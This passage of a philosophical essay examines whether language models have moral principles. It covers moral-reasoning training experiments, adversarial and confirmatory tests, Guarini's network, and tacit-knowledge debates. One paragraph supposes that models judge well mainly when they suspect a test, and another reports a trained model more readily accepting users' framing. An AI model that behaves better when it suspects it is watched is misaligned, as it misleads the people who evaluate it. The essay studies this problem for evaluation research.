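Random guessing among three answers would score 33%, so the starting figure of 24.9% is suspiciously low. The model may have failed to learn the format of the task, in which case some of the gain has nothing to do with morality. The intermediate steps are also a problem. DeepSeek wrote them to explain the correct judgement, which it was given in its prompt, and they are part of the input in the paper's formula for the method. If the test cases came with steps written in this way, the small model could have taken the answer from them. An accuracy of 67.6% suggests that it did not simply do that, but a trial in which the model wrote its own steps, without being given the answer, would remove the doubt. The test cases also came from the same collection as the training cases, so a success would show transfer to more cases of the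 same kind but would be little evidence of good judgement in unfamiliar dilemmas.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested a larger shift, from dilemmas in classic literature to everyday requests for advice. The training, which halved their model's order effect while its accuracy on fables fell, used 156 dilemmas from four works, including *Les Misérables*. A logic program had confirmed that the character in each dilemma could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The model argued each dilemma from the standpoint of five ethical theories and was rewarded for arguments that it judged to be good. The researchers then tested it on 1,391 requests for advice.

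The model carried over a manner of speaking to the new dilemmas. The share of indirect, hedging answers fell from 25.5% to 6.2%, but the model became somewhat easier to sway, accepting the user's framing of the problem in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. When the researchers presented each quarrel once from each side, the model took the narrator's side both times in 44.0% of quarrels, about as often as before (45.3%). Under all five theories, its arguments used "must" and "should" more and "because" less. When told to argue like a Kantian, it even used Kant's vocabulary less often than it had earlier in training.

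So a model can learn something general from moral cases and apply it to quite different ones, but what it learns may be a tendency to sound decisive rather than a moral principle. Other researchers have found that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly, which makes it more important to check which tendencies have spread. The experiment doesn't rule out teaching principles through training, because it rewarded good arguments, not correct or consistent verdicts.

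### The facsimile problem

A model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and co-authors including Joshua May, calls this the facsimile problem.

Haas and colleagues propose two sort of test. Adversarial tests are meant to expose imitation, using questions that the models have not seen and whose obvious answer is wrong. The UAB Reporter mentions an example from the paper involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes a half-brother. This could happen if a man donated sperm to his infertile son, who would then raise a child who was genetically his half-brother. No relatives have slept together and the child's genetic parents are unrelated, but the description sounds like incest, so a model that judged by similarity in wording might condemn the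 family for it. A model that had learned what people object to in incest would not, though it might raise other worries, such as whether the son felt free to refuse.

Confirmatory tests look for positive evidence of competence. May describes questions with many replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not, so researchers can see which changes alter the verdict. In the sperm donation case, they could change the season, which should not affect the verdict, or add that the father threatened to disinherit his son, which should. Each kind of test makes up for a weakness in the other. A model that approved of every strange family arrangement would pass the adversarial question by luck, but changing the parts would reveal the problem. A model could also respond correctly to changes in well-known cases because its training text discusses those changes, and only an unfamiliar case would reveal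 that.

A model that passed both tests might still lack principles, because the proposal is about competence, which Dancy's particularist could also have. But passing would make the cruder explanations much less plausible. A model cannot reach correct verdicts on hundreds of new combinations of features by recalling old verdicts, and it can do so by comparing the new cases with familiar ones only if it compares the features that matter.

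### Which cases are new?

Testing how models judge unfamiliar dilemmas depends on knowing that a dilemma is new to the model. Most developers keep their training data secret, so outside researchers can't search it for the dilemma or for similar ones. Even recent material, such as the Reddit posts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, may describe situations much like those in older text that the model was trained on.

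They can also test for memorisation from outside, as Fascendini and colleagues did. Such a test can show that a model has seen a case before, but not that the case is new to it. If a model continues a riddle word for word from its first 40%, it has almost certainly seen the riddle before. If it can't, it may still have seen the riddle, or retellings of it, and retained the answer.

Dilemmas also become less novel once they are published. The half-brother example has been in *Nature* since February 2026, and journalists have written about it, so later models may have learned which mistake it tests for. Prior exposure doesn't always raise scores. The forum post *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* found that Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models broke the rules significantly more often on a widely published safety prompt and on rewordings of about the same length. The post suggests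 that some newer models learn the rule but respond differently to wording close to the well-known prompt. If so, publishing a dilemma can make a model look either better or worse than it is. Keeping a large family of related cases private and using each one only a few times would reduce this problem but make results harder for others to check.

Unusual cases also have the drawback of looking like tests, since few people write to a chatbot about a runaway trolley. Responses from recent models sometimes include a suspicion that the prompt is a test, as Anthropic has reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strange dilemmas are probably more likely than ordinary ones to raise that suspicion.

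A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the answers, but the effect can then be large. Suppose a model judges well 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 60% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of test cases and 10% of ordinary conversations, it will judge well in about 92% of the tests (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60) and 64% of the conversations (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60). These figures are invented, and adding more test cases of the same kind would not provide real ones, since most of those would arouse suspicion too.

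A model might give correct verdicts on new cases only when it detects signs of a test. That would weaken inferences from its test answers to its ordinary conduct more than it would weaken the claim that the model has a principle. Something still has to produce the correct verdicts, and it could be a principle that the model fails to use the rest of the time.

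## Can a network sort moral cases correctly without having principles?

People learn the word "wrong" by hearing it applied to a limited number of acts, and can then apply it to new ones. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that this would be impossible unless wrong acts had something in common that learners could pick up. If so, any judge who handles new moral cases well has found a pattern, and particularists have to explain why the pattern isn't a principle. Researchers can study this with small neural networks, because they can choose every case a network learns from and then inspect what it has learned.

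### The argument from patterns

The argument targets the claim that wrong acts share no feature describable without moral words. Tsu (2012) explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* that Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow the shared feature to be very complicated. It may also be disjunctive, so that every wrong act has feature F₁ or F₂ or F₃, though no single one of these belongs to them all. The listed features must be ones that new acts can also have, because a list of the acts themselves would give no verdict on the next one. The three philosophers add that moral words apply because of how things are in other respects. This is why we can ask someone who opposes contraception on the grounds that it is unnatural why he doesn't also oppose spectacles.

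One reply is that only people who already have a moral concept can see the pattern. Tsu takes this from the philosopher John McDowell, and gives the example of a man who dances in colourful costumes for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety. An outsider could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common physically, and still not know what else counts as filial piety. *Patterns, Particularism and Seeing the Similarity* (2002) draws from Wittgenstein the related view that seeing things as similar is basic and does not depend on a rule.

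This reply is harder to make for a machine. A network has only the descriptions it receives, so if it reliably sorts new cases, the descriptions must contain a pattern. But they may also contain moral concepts. If a story calls the victims "innocent", for example, whoever wrote it has already made part of the moral judgment.

Another reply is that the pattern has no finite description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Holton defends a version of particularism on which some principle explains each moral truth, but no finite set of principles explains them all. Whether or not this is true of morality, a trained network's verdicts have a finite description, because its connection strengths fix its answer to every input. But both sides generally agree that a function from non-moral facts to verdicts doesn't by itself count as a principle, since it may be an enormous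 list of alternatives, full of irrelevant detail, that explains nothing. Learning from finitely many cases therefore guarantees some pattern in a network's verdicts, but not one in which morally relevant features have regular effects.

Dancy's own reply appeals to Rosch's prototypes. In her experiments, people took longer to identify a penguin as a bird than a robin, which is hard to explain if they checked both for the same shared feature. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that likeness to a prototype is itself a disjunctive feature. Tsu objects in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?* (2020) that the most typical members of a category have all the central features together, and that a list of alternatives can't explain why some members are more typical than others.

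This objection works against the simple list "c₁ or c₂ or c₃ or c₄ or c₅", but not against a slightly richer one. Suppose an act is wrong when it has at least three of the five features. This is equivalent to a list of ten alternatives, one for each set of three features, and an act with all five is more typical than an act with three. So a judge who compares acts to a prototype may still be following something with a short general description. Whether it amounts to a set of principles depends on what the features are and how they affect the verdict.

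### Dancy's suggestion about networks

In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy denied that people who learn moral concepts from examples must rely on similarities that only a generalist can accept. He suggested that artificial neural networks might show how such learning works. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, splits this suggestion into two claims, that networks may be able to generalise from old cases to new ones and that they may do so without any general principles. A network does follow rules in one sense, since a fixed procedure adjusts its connections, but these are not rules about right and wrong.

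Tsu defends the suggestion by drawing on the philosopher Paul Churchland. Churchland holds that the patterns of brain activity that fall under a moral concept resemble one another and cluster around prototypes, but that no single feature is common to all of them. Another philosopher, Andy Clark, accepts this but still considers rules central, because people need them as summaries of past judgements when they solve moral problems together. Tsu replies that a rule can summarise judgements without having governed them. Likewise, a principle that fits a network's verdicts may not have governed them.

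### Teaching a network about Jack and Jill

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, tested Dancy's suggestion in a series of papers from 2006 to 2013. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes an early version of Guarini's network that learned from 22 cases. For example, Jack could permissibly kill Jill if this saved innocent lives, but not if it made him a lot of money. Guarini trained the later version, the Moral Case Classifier, on 59 cases and tested it on 267.

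In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases add one or more of six motives and eight consequences. The network processes a case one phrase at a time, with each phrase encoded as eight numbers. These enter eight input units, which feed 24 hidden units, which feed a single output unit. After each phrase, the network copies the hidden values to 24 context units, which send them back to the hidden units along with the next phrase, so information about "Jill kills Jack" is still available when the network processes "in self-defence". Guarini set the correct output to 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones.

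He also gave the network feedback while it was still reading a case, not only at the end. This always made training faster, and some networks could not learn the task without it.

| Case | Network's verdict | Role |
|---|---|---|
| One person allows the other to die and is freed from an imposed burden | Permissible | 4 training cases, 33 test cases |
| One person kills the other and is freed from an imposed burden | Impermissible | 4 training cases, 33 test cases |
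| Jill kills Jack | Impermissible | Test only |
| Jill [unfamiliar word] Jack and is freed from an imposed burden | Permissible | Test only |

Neither of the two 2013 papers gives an overall score for the 267 test cases, but the network got all 66 cases about imposed burdens right by the standard of its training. It therefore did more than memorise its training cases, although it had plenty of capacity to memorise them. If every context unit feeds every hidden unit, as is usual in this design, the network has 792 adjustable connections (8 × 24 + 24 × 24 + 24), more than thirteen for each training case.

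The test cases mostly recombined familiar phrases, though, so each was close to several training cases. Someone who judged them by their similarity to those training cases would also do well.

### What Guarini found inside

The cases about imposed burdens come from Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on abortion. In her example, you wake up connected to a violinist who needs your kidneys for nine months and will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson compares this with a pregnancy that results from rape. Some people who think you may disconnect the violinist, but that abortion is wrong even after rape, find the comparison persuasive and change their minds. Guarini, who takes no side on abortion, wanted to know how someone could judge two cases differently and still see them as alike.

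Guarini treated the 24 hidden values for each case as a point in a 24-dimensional space, where nearby points represent cases that the network handles similarly. This space formed as the network learned the verdicts, without anyone labelling which cases were alike. He then used principal component analysis, which rotates the space so that the first axis follows the direction in which the points vary most, the second follows the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. He drew each case as a coloured cone, using its position, size, direction and colours to show fourteen axes at once.

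The first axis separated all 326 cases by verdict, with permissible cases to the left of zero and impermissible ones to the right. In general, cases lay further right the more features they had such as killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents, and further left the more they had such as self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering. Features also added up on the fifth axis, where permissible cases scored high if they involved freedom from a burden or saving many innocent lives, and higher still if they involved both.

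In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as it was trained to, but by Guarini's measure the case lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. Guarini explains this in his companion paper in the journal *Topoi* by distinguishing two stages. The connections into the hidden units make killing count against the act and freedom from the burden count in its favour, with freedom weighing more. The connections from the hidden units to the output keep both directions but change their relative weight, so that killing outweighs freedom.

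This is why Guarini thinks contributory principles describe what the network learned. His principles specify only whether a feature counts for or against an action. How much it counts may depend on the context, so planning might make a killing worse in a bank robbery and less bad in a just war, where it can stop the killing from escalating. The principles can also have enabling conditions, if the list is short enough for someone to reason with. Guarini didn't program any such principle into the network, and the network cannot state one. He describes the principles as implicit in the strengths of its connections.

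The main alternative he considers is that killing to escape a burden counts against an act only as a whole, with no separate contribution from its parts. Taken alone, the verdicts fit this reading, since the network condemned all 37 killings of this kind. But the reading doesn't explain why adding freedom from a burden moves a case towards the permissible side, while killing moves it the other way.

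Guarini makes a similar point about people, using three cases in which a large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave. To save everyone inside, the others must kill him in the first case, wound him gravely in the second, and merely ask him to make an effort in the third. The first case is morally more like the second than the third, even for someone who thinks the people inside may act in all three. If the need to save lives cancelled the badness of killing and wounding, all three would be equally unobjectionable. In his earlier *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he also doubts that Dancy's particularism can explain why some cases seem more alike than others.

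He also argues that nobody could generalise to new cases if features had no default direction, because a learner would have to store a separate verdict for each combination. This goes too far. Suppose a trolley can take either of two tracks, with five people on one and nobody on the other. Pulling the lever is right if the five are on the track ahead and wrong if they are on the side track. If both situations are equally common, neither pulling the lever nor the position of the five favours either verdict by itself. Yet a learner could pick up this pattern from a few examples and apply it to new cases that differ in irrelevant details, such as the trolley's colour or the day of the week.

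A generalist can answer that these two features together determine whether people survive, and that saving lives always counts in the same direction. That seems right, but it changes what researchers should look for, because the features with regular effects may be ones the network computes from the description rather than phrases in it.

### Does a principle that fits show that the network uses it?

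Further tests could fill some gaps in Guarini's evidence. He treats the unfamiliar word as a blank, but the network receives it as a row of numbers, like any other word, and those numbers might shift the verdict either way. To interpret the "permissible" verdict, we need to know how the network classifies a case in which Jill does the unfamiliar thing to Jack and nothing else happens. If that case is also classified as permissible, freedom from the burden may have made no difference. Guarini also says that he never directly trained the network on cases like "Jill kills Jack", but those words also open longer training cases. If his feedback at that point was already "impermissible", the network had in effect learned this verdict in training.

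The arrangement of cases also needs a baseline. Cases that share phrases give the network similar inputs, so they might lie near one another even before training. Any network that has learned to separate two verdicts is also likely to show that separation somewhere in its hidden values. Plotting the same cases in an untrained network, and in one trained on randomly shuffled verdicts, would show how much of the structure comes from learning about permissibility.

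The out-of-place case depends on how Guarini measured distance. He used Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely a group of cases is spread. In one dimension, it is

D = |x − μ| / σ,

where x is the position of the case, μ is the mean of the group and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose the impermissible cases have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the permissible ones have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 3.5. A case at 2 is then three units from the impermissible mean and seven from the permissible one. But its Mahalanobis distances are 3 and 2, so it counts as closer to the permissible cases. Jill's case might have come out as it did because the permissible cases were more varied, and not because freedom from the burden outweighed killing at the first stage. Guarini accepts that other measures could give different results, and says that contributory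 principles are compatible with many of them.

Even if all these tests supported him, the same principles could fit the verdicts of a judge who only compared new cases with remembered ones. For example, she might remember four cases. To judge a new case, she counts the phrases it shares with each remembered case, then adds that count if the remembered case was permissible and subtracts it if not. The table shows how she judges someone who kills in self-defence.

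| Remembered case | Verdict | Phrases shared | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills for money | Impermissible | 1 | −1 |
| Kills out of revenge | Impermissible | 1 | −1 |
| Kills in self-defence and saves many innocents | Permissible | 2 | +2 |
| Allows to die in self-defence | Permissible | 1 | +1 |

The total is +1, so she permits the act. Now take another judge, who remembers no cases but gives killing a weight of −1 and self-defence a weight of +2. He also gets +1, and the two will agree on every other case as well. To see why, let xⱼ be 1 if the new case contains phrase j and 0 if not, let sᵢⱼ record the same for remembered case i, and let yᵢ be 1 or −1 depending on the verdict in that case. The first judge's score is

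Σᵢ yᵢ (Σⱼ xⱼsᵢⱼ) = Σⱼ xⱼ (Σᵢ yᵢsᵢⱼ) = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ,

where wⱼ is the number of permissible remembered cases that contain phrase j minus the number of impermissible ones. Comparing cases in this way is mathematically the same as adding up contributory weights.

We could conclude that the first judge has contributory principles after all, or that a judge can fit such principles without having them. Guarini's network resembles the second judge in one respect, because after training it keeps only the strengths of its connections and no list of cases. But a map of the network's similarity space is evidence that a principle fits the network, not that the principle guides its verdicts.

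Changing the hidden values would test more directly what produces the verdicts. Guarini could find the direction in the 24-dimensional space that separates killing from allowing to die, move a case along it, and check whether the output shifts as predicted by the principle that killing counts against an act. If the same change had the same effect whatever the motive and consequences, that would be good reason to think the network uses something like this principle. If each combination of motive and consequences needed its own adjustment, the principle would be only a convenient summary of the verdicts.

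### Changing a verdict

People sometimes revise a moral verdict because they notice it doesn't fit another. Guarini's network has a similar mismatch when it classifies a case as impermissible even though the case's hidden values are close to those of permissible cases, but it has no mechanism for detecting or responding to the mismatch. He suggests that a separate, higher-level system could read the hidden values, detect the similarity and look for a reason to treat the cases differently. Such a system might also try to put the implicit principles into words, and could get them wrong.

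New concepts are harder for the network to handle. Descriptions of a rape and an enslavement may share no phrases, but someone who learns the concept of autonomy can suddenly see that both acts violate it. For the network to make this connection, Guarini might have to redescribe all the relevant training cases and retrain it. He doubts that people learn this way, because their view of a case can change at once. He suggests, very tentatively, that a handful of new cases might be enough to update the network, but another system would still have to recognise violations of autonomy.

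This gives Dancy's particularist some support. The network did well when someone else had already chosen which features to describe, and much of the skill that particularists admire is seeing what is relevant in a situation nobody has yet described. Even its fourteen motives and consequences included phrases about self-defence and the innocent, which carry some moral judgement.

### From 24 hidden units to a language model

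Guarini warns that his results may not hold for more complex systems. But they do show that training on cases and verdicts, without any stated principles, can produce a network in which features of a case seem to push the verdict in regular directions. So we can't conclude that a language model lacks principles just because it contains no list of them or because it learned from examples.

We also can't infer that a language model's principles, if it has any, emerged in the same way. Guarini's network was trained only on cases, whereas a language model's training text also includes stated principles, from the Ten Commandments and Kant to parents telling children to keep their promises. When breaking a promise counts against an act in the model's verdicts, the model may have generalised from stories about broken promises, learned the stated principle, or both. Even Delphi started as a language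 model, so it had probably been trained on many such principles before it was trained on moral verdicts.

A language model also has to find the relevant features in ordinary prose, which Guarini's network never had to do. Many texts discuss both rape and enslavement, and the model can learn from them that the two have something in common. It can use a new concept that a user explains in the prompt, without retraining. It can also give reasons for its verdicts, though these may not be what produced those verdicts.

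Large language models are harder to analyze than Guarini's network because they are much larger. Guarini could display more than half of his network's 24 dimensions in one picture, while a large language model has thousands of hidden values for each word at each of many layers. With so many values, a researcher looking for a direction that matches some moral principle has a good chance of finding one, whether or not it affects the model's verdict.

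Researchers could come closer to Guarini's experiment by removing general moral statements from a small language model's training text, leaving only stories and people's verdicts on them. They could then compare it with a model trained on the full text. If both models treated extorted promises differently from free ones in kinds of stories that were absent from their training text, the general statements would not have been necessary for learning the distinction. If only the model trained on the full text did so, it probably learned the distinction partly from those statements.

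## What more than right answers does tacit knowledge of a rule require?

A judge who remembers cases and a judge who adds up weights can agree on every verdict, so we can't tell from their verdicts which of them has principles. The same difficulty arises in grammar. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) imagined two grammars of English, one modelled on Latin and one modern, that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first, boys at another learn it from the second, and all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned it.

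For Quine, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. When two grammars allow the same sentences, native speakers conform to both, but on his view neither guides them. Chomsky thought that native speakers follow one particular set of rules, although they cannot state it. Quine asked what evidence could show that they follow one grammar rather than the other. He thought it would have to come from something else speakers are disposed to do, such as accepting some inferences and rejecting others. King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that Chomsky never answered Quine adequately, though King says most philosophers think he did.

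Quine's question also applies to a model that condemns breaking a promise unless the promise was extorted. The principle fits the model's verdicts but may not guide them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares this to a cyclist rounding a corner. Equations of physics describe her movements, but she need not know any of them.

Rival principles often give different verdicts on some case, as the ones about promises and harm did when Maya's neighbour found a free lift, and such a case can be used to tell them apart. Quine's challenge still applies to rules that give the same verdict on every case.

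### Evans's language of a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, proposed an answer in 1981 using a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences such as "John is bald". One theory of this language has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21 axioms, one for the meaning of each name and predicate and one for how to combine them. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence.

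Evans thought that the theories nevertheless make different claims about speakers. Wright (1986) explains in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* that the list implies 100 separate inner states, one for each sentence. The shorter theory implies 20, each helping to explain how the speaker understands ten sentences. We can tell which is right by looking at how speakers gain and lose understanding. If speakers who have encountered "John is bald" and "Harry is happy" immediately understand "John is happy", they probably have a state for each word. The same is true if an injury that stops them understanding one sentence about John tends to stop them understanding the other nine.

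Martin Davies imagined a speaker whose pattern of loss would be misleading. She stores all 100 meanings separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, and when a supply fails, she forgets a whole group of sentences, just as if she had forgotten a single word, even though she has only a list. Davies therefore added revision to Evans's evidence. If a speaker with tacit knowledge of the rule learns that a name refers to someone else, a single change should correct her understanding of all ten sentences that contain it.

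### A hundred moral verdicts

We can build the same contrast for moral verdicts. Suppose two programs judge ten kinds of act in ten circumstances and give each verdict as a mark. A positive mark means the act is wrong, a higher mark means it is worse, and a negative mark means it is permissible. The table shows nine of the 100 verdicts.

| | Out of laziness (+1) | For money (+2) | To save a life (−7) |
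|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise (4) | 5 | 6 | −3 |
| Telling a lie (5) | 6 | 7 | −2 |
| Taking a stranger's bicycle (6) | 7 | 8 | −1 |

One program, List, stores the 100 marks and looks up the one it needs. The other, Sum, stores only the numbers in brackets, ten for the acts and ten for the circumstances. It calculates

m = a + c,

where a is the number for the act and c is the number for the circumstance. The programs give identical verdicts, so no question about these 100 cases could tell them apart.

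Changing a stored number distinguishes List from Sum. If we change List's mark for breaking a promise out of laziness from 5 to 7, that verdict changes and the other 99 stay the same. If we change Sum's number for breaking a promise from 4 to 6, all ten verdicts on broken promises rise by two, and the three in the table become 7, 8 and −1. A researcher who recorded only "wrong" or "permissible" would miss the change in these three cases, because none of the marks crosses zero. Researchers who change something inside a language model should therefore look at its probabilities as well as its final verdicts.

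The programs would also differ in how many verdicts a learner has to see. A learner who stores each verdict separately has to see all 100, but one who assumes that the marks are sums can work out 81 of them from 19 well-chosen verdicts, such as those in one row and one column of the full grid. For example, the mark for lying for money is the mark for lying out of laziness, plus the mark for breaking a promise for money, minus the mark for breaking a promise out of laziness: 6 + 6 − 5 = 7.

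Sum also needs an instruction to add its two numbers. This corresponds to the rule for combining names with predicates, and Wright objects that Evans's 20 states leave that rule with nothing to describe. Revision can also help with this objection. Suppose a third program had a separate adding instruction for each kind of act. Changing how acts and circumstances combine would take ten edits in that program, but only one in Sum, where it would affect all 100 verdicts. Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, says Davies uses revision similarly, to distinguish Evans's shorter theory from one that builds the combining rule into each predicate.

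Thornton doubts that revision settles the matter, because a misleading mechanism like the nutrient supply might exist for revision too. For example, we could give List a device that copies any change in one mark to the other nine in its row. One edit would then alter ten verdicts, although List would still look each one up separately. But we could expose the device by switching it off before making the edit. Only one verdict would then change, which would show that the copying device is general but the process that produces each verdict is not.

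Wright's main objection is that evidence about causes doesn't require us to talk about meaning. We could keep the list of 100 meanings and add that a single brain state is involved in every sentence about John. Likewise, we could say that one component of Sum affects ten verdicts without calling it a principle about promises. It would be reasonable to call it one, though, if it responded only to promises, however they were worded, and always made the verdict harsher, because those are the effects a contributory principle about promises describes.

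### Davies's three conditions

Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule. Budding, who applies Davies's account to language models, calls them semantic description, causal systematicity and syntactic structure. Semantic description requires that the system's inputs and outputs mean something. A language model takes in a story and puts out a word such as "wrong", so Budding thinks it clearly meets this condition.

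The main condition is causal systematicity, which requires one inner mechanism to produce the answers in all the input-output pairs that share a pattern. Davies calls this mechanism a causal common factor. Sum has one for broken promises because the same stored number contributes to all ten verdicts, whereas List has none because each verdict comes from its own entry.

Syntactic structure here has little to do with grammar and requires inputs of the same kind to share a physical property that engages the common mechanism. In Sum, this property could be a code for "promise" that appears in the input whenever the act breaks a promise.

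Davies doubted that neural networks could meet this last condition. Many networks represent a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern varies with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no property, nothing guarantees that the same mechanism will process both.

Budding replies that the property need not be identical. Language models represent words with similar meanings as similar vectors, and she argues that this is enough for them to process similar inputs in similar ways, and so to meet a weaker version of the condition.

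In most current models, the first layer gives "coffee" the same vector in both phrases, and later layers add the context. For a repeated word, these models therefore come closer to meeting Davies's original condition than Budding's reply suggests. The condition is harder to meet for moral features, which can be expressed in very different words. One story may say that Maya "promised", another that she "gave her word", and a third that she nodded when her neighbour asked whether he could count on her. The later layers have to map all three to a common representation.

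Closeness also comes in degrees, and it may follow the wrong similarities. "She promised to drive him" and "She never promised to drive him" are alike in topic and wording, but only the first describes a promise. Someone who judges new cases by their likeness to remembered ones would also meet the weaker condition, since similar cases would remind her of similar ones. Whether a model has a moral principle therefore depends mostly on causal systematicity.

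### What an edited fact reveals

Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They disrupted a model's internal activity until it stopped giving the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. Certain middle layers mattered most. The researchers then changed some of the weights in those layers so that the model placed the tower in a different city.

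The edit also changed the model's answers when the question was worded differently. In one of Budding's examples, a model edited to put the tower in Berlin mentions passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Most unrelated facts stayed the same. If the model had stored each sentence about the tower separately, editing one should have left the others unchanged. Budding concludes that the edited part is a kind of causal common factor, and that this is preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in at least some language models.

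Budding also gives reasons for caution. Some edits did not carry over to rewordings of the edited fact, or affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) later found that edits worked about as well in places other than those the locating method picked out, so the method may not find where the model stores a fact. A fact may also be spread over several layers, and one group of units may serve several facts. GPT-J, the model Budding discusses, was already an early one when she wrote.

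A successful edit also shows less about the original mechanism than it seems to. Writing "Berlin" strongly enough into the weights might override whatever produced "Paris" before, even a collection of separate memories. Removing a component is a better test of what it did. If the model then loses all its answers about the tower and no others, the component was probably involved in producing them.

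Even a perfect result of this kind would not settle whether models follow moral principles, because the tower's location is a single fact. A version of List that could recognise a case in any wording would use the same entry for every paraphrase of breaking a promise out of laziness. Changing that entry would alter the verdict on all of them, so it would be a common factor for the paraphrases, but the change would have no effect on the verdict on breaking a promise for money. To find a principle about promises, researchers need a component whose removal changes verdicts on broken promises to give a lift, lend money or keep a secret, while leaving verdicts on lies and thefts largely unchanged.

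A judge who decides new cases by comparing them with remembered ones would show another pattern. Suppose we reversed her remembered verdict on someone who broke a promise to visit a sick friend. Her verdicts would shift on other broken promises, but also on stories about sick friends in which nobody promised anything, because those stories resemble the remembered one too.

### A network that stopped using a list

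At least one small network has moved from something like List to something like Sum. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock. With 113 hours on the clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The researchers showed the network some of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

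The network soon got every training example right but did badly on new sums, as we would expect if it had memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it also got nearly all the new sums right. By then it was treating numbers as angles and adding them by rotating around a circle. Its answers to the training examples were the same as before, but it now produced them by a general method.

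The researchers tracked the change by switching off either the general mechanism, to measure how well the network did from memory alone, or everything else, to measure how well the mechanism did. The mechanism formed before performance on new sums jumped, so for a while the network had a general method but still gave wrong answers because the memorised material interfered. A language model could likewise have a moral principle and still give bad verdicts on new cases because other processes overwhelm the principle.

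Beckmann and Queloz mention a similar conflict in logic. Researchers found a mechanism in language models that handles the form of an argument correctly, but associations with the argument's content can override it. The models were therefore less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as that all apples are "vegetations".

The arithmetic network changed methods only when training penalised large weights, which discouraged it from keeping a memorised table. Large language models may have less need for one general method. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is around 92 while others work out its last digit, and together they produce 95. Beckmann and Queloz consider such parallel mechanisms normal, and think a model is under little pressure to learn a single elegant rule when many crude ones work.

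This makes Davies's condition harder to apply, because no single mechanism performs the addition. Wright's own proposal is more flexible, since he suggests that a system could embody the information in a theory without having a separate state for each axiom. On this view, several mechanisms could together embody a principle about promises, but the same group should handle every kind of promise. If one group handled promises between friends and an unrelated group handled promises in business, the model would have two narrower rules that happened to agree.

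### Could the right behaviour be enough?

Some philosophers would say that tacit knowledge of a rule doesn't depend on the mechanism behind the verdicts. Interpretationists, including Daniel Dennett, think that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it is part of the best way to make sense of its behaviour. Dispositionalists hold that believing something just is being disposed to act, speak and reason in certain ways. On either view, a model that judged promises well across a rich enough range of situations would know the principle about promises.

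We treat people this way. Maya's friends can tell that she takes promises seriously without knowing anything about her neurons. If a scan showed that her brain handled promises to friends and promises to colleagues in different places, they probably wouldn't conclude that she had never had a principle about promises. Some philosophers also think of knowing a language as an ability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Anthony Kenny, who describes it as the ability to speak and understand the language, and perhaps to read it.

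Behaviour also includes more than verdicts. Quine was willing to consider what inferences a speaker would accept, and Evans's patterns of learning and loss are largely behavioural too. Researchers could tell a model that in an imaginary country a promise counts only if the speaker touches wood, then see whether its verdicts change for promises of every kind. A model that had only a fixed list of verdicts could not adapt this way. But a model that did adapt might have worked out a general rule from the prompt without having had one before.

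The view remains controversial when applied to language models. Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul propose that models have "instrumental knowledge", and treat the models' appropriate outputs as evidence that they have inferred a task's structure. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, object that this treats language models as agents when they are only models. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine arguments meant to debunk the idea that language models have minds.

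The best-known objection to behaviour-based views comes from Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. It would talk as well as a person, but only by looking up each reply. A moral version would store a verdict on every case anyone could describe. It would have all the right dispositions, but most people would deny that it knew any principle. If they are right, knowing a principle requires more than the right behaviour.

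A defender can reply that nobody could build such a table. If a case can have or lack each of 100 features, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible cases, or about 10³⁰, far more than the number of weights in any model. Wright similarly argues that a finite system that understands a language with infinitely many sentences must work from a finite base, because we have no idea how to build a computer that holds infinitely many independent pieces of information. A real model that judged well over an open-ended range of cases would therefore have to use something more general than a table.

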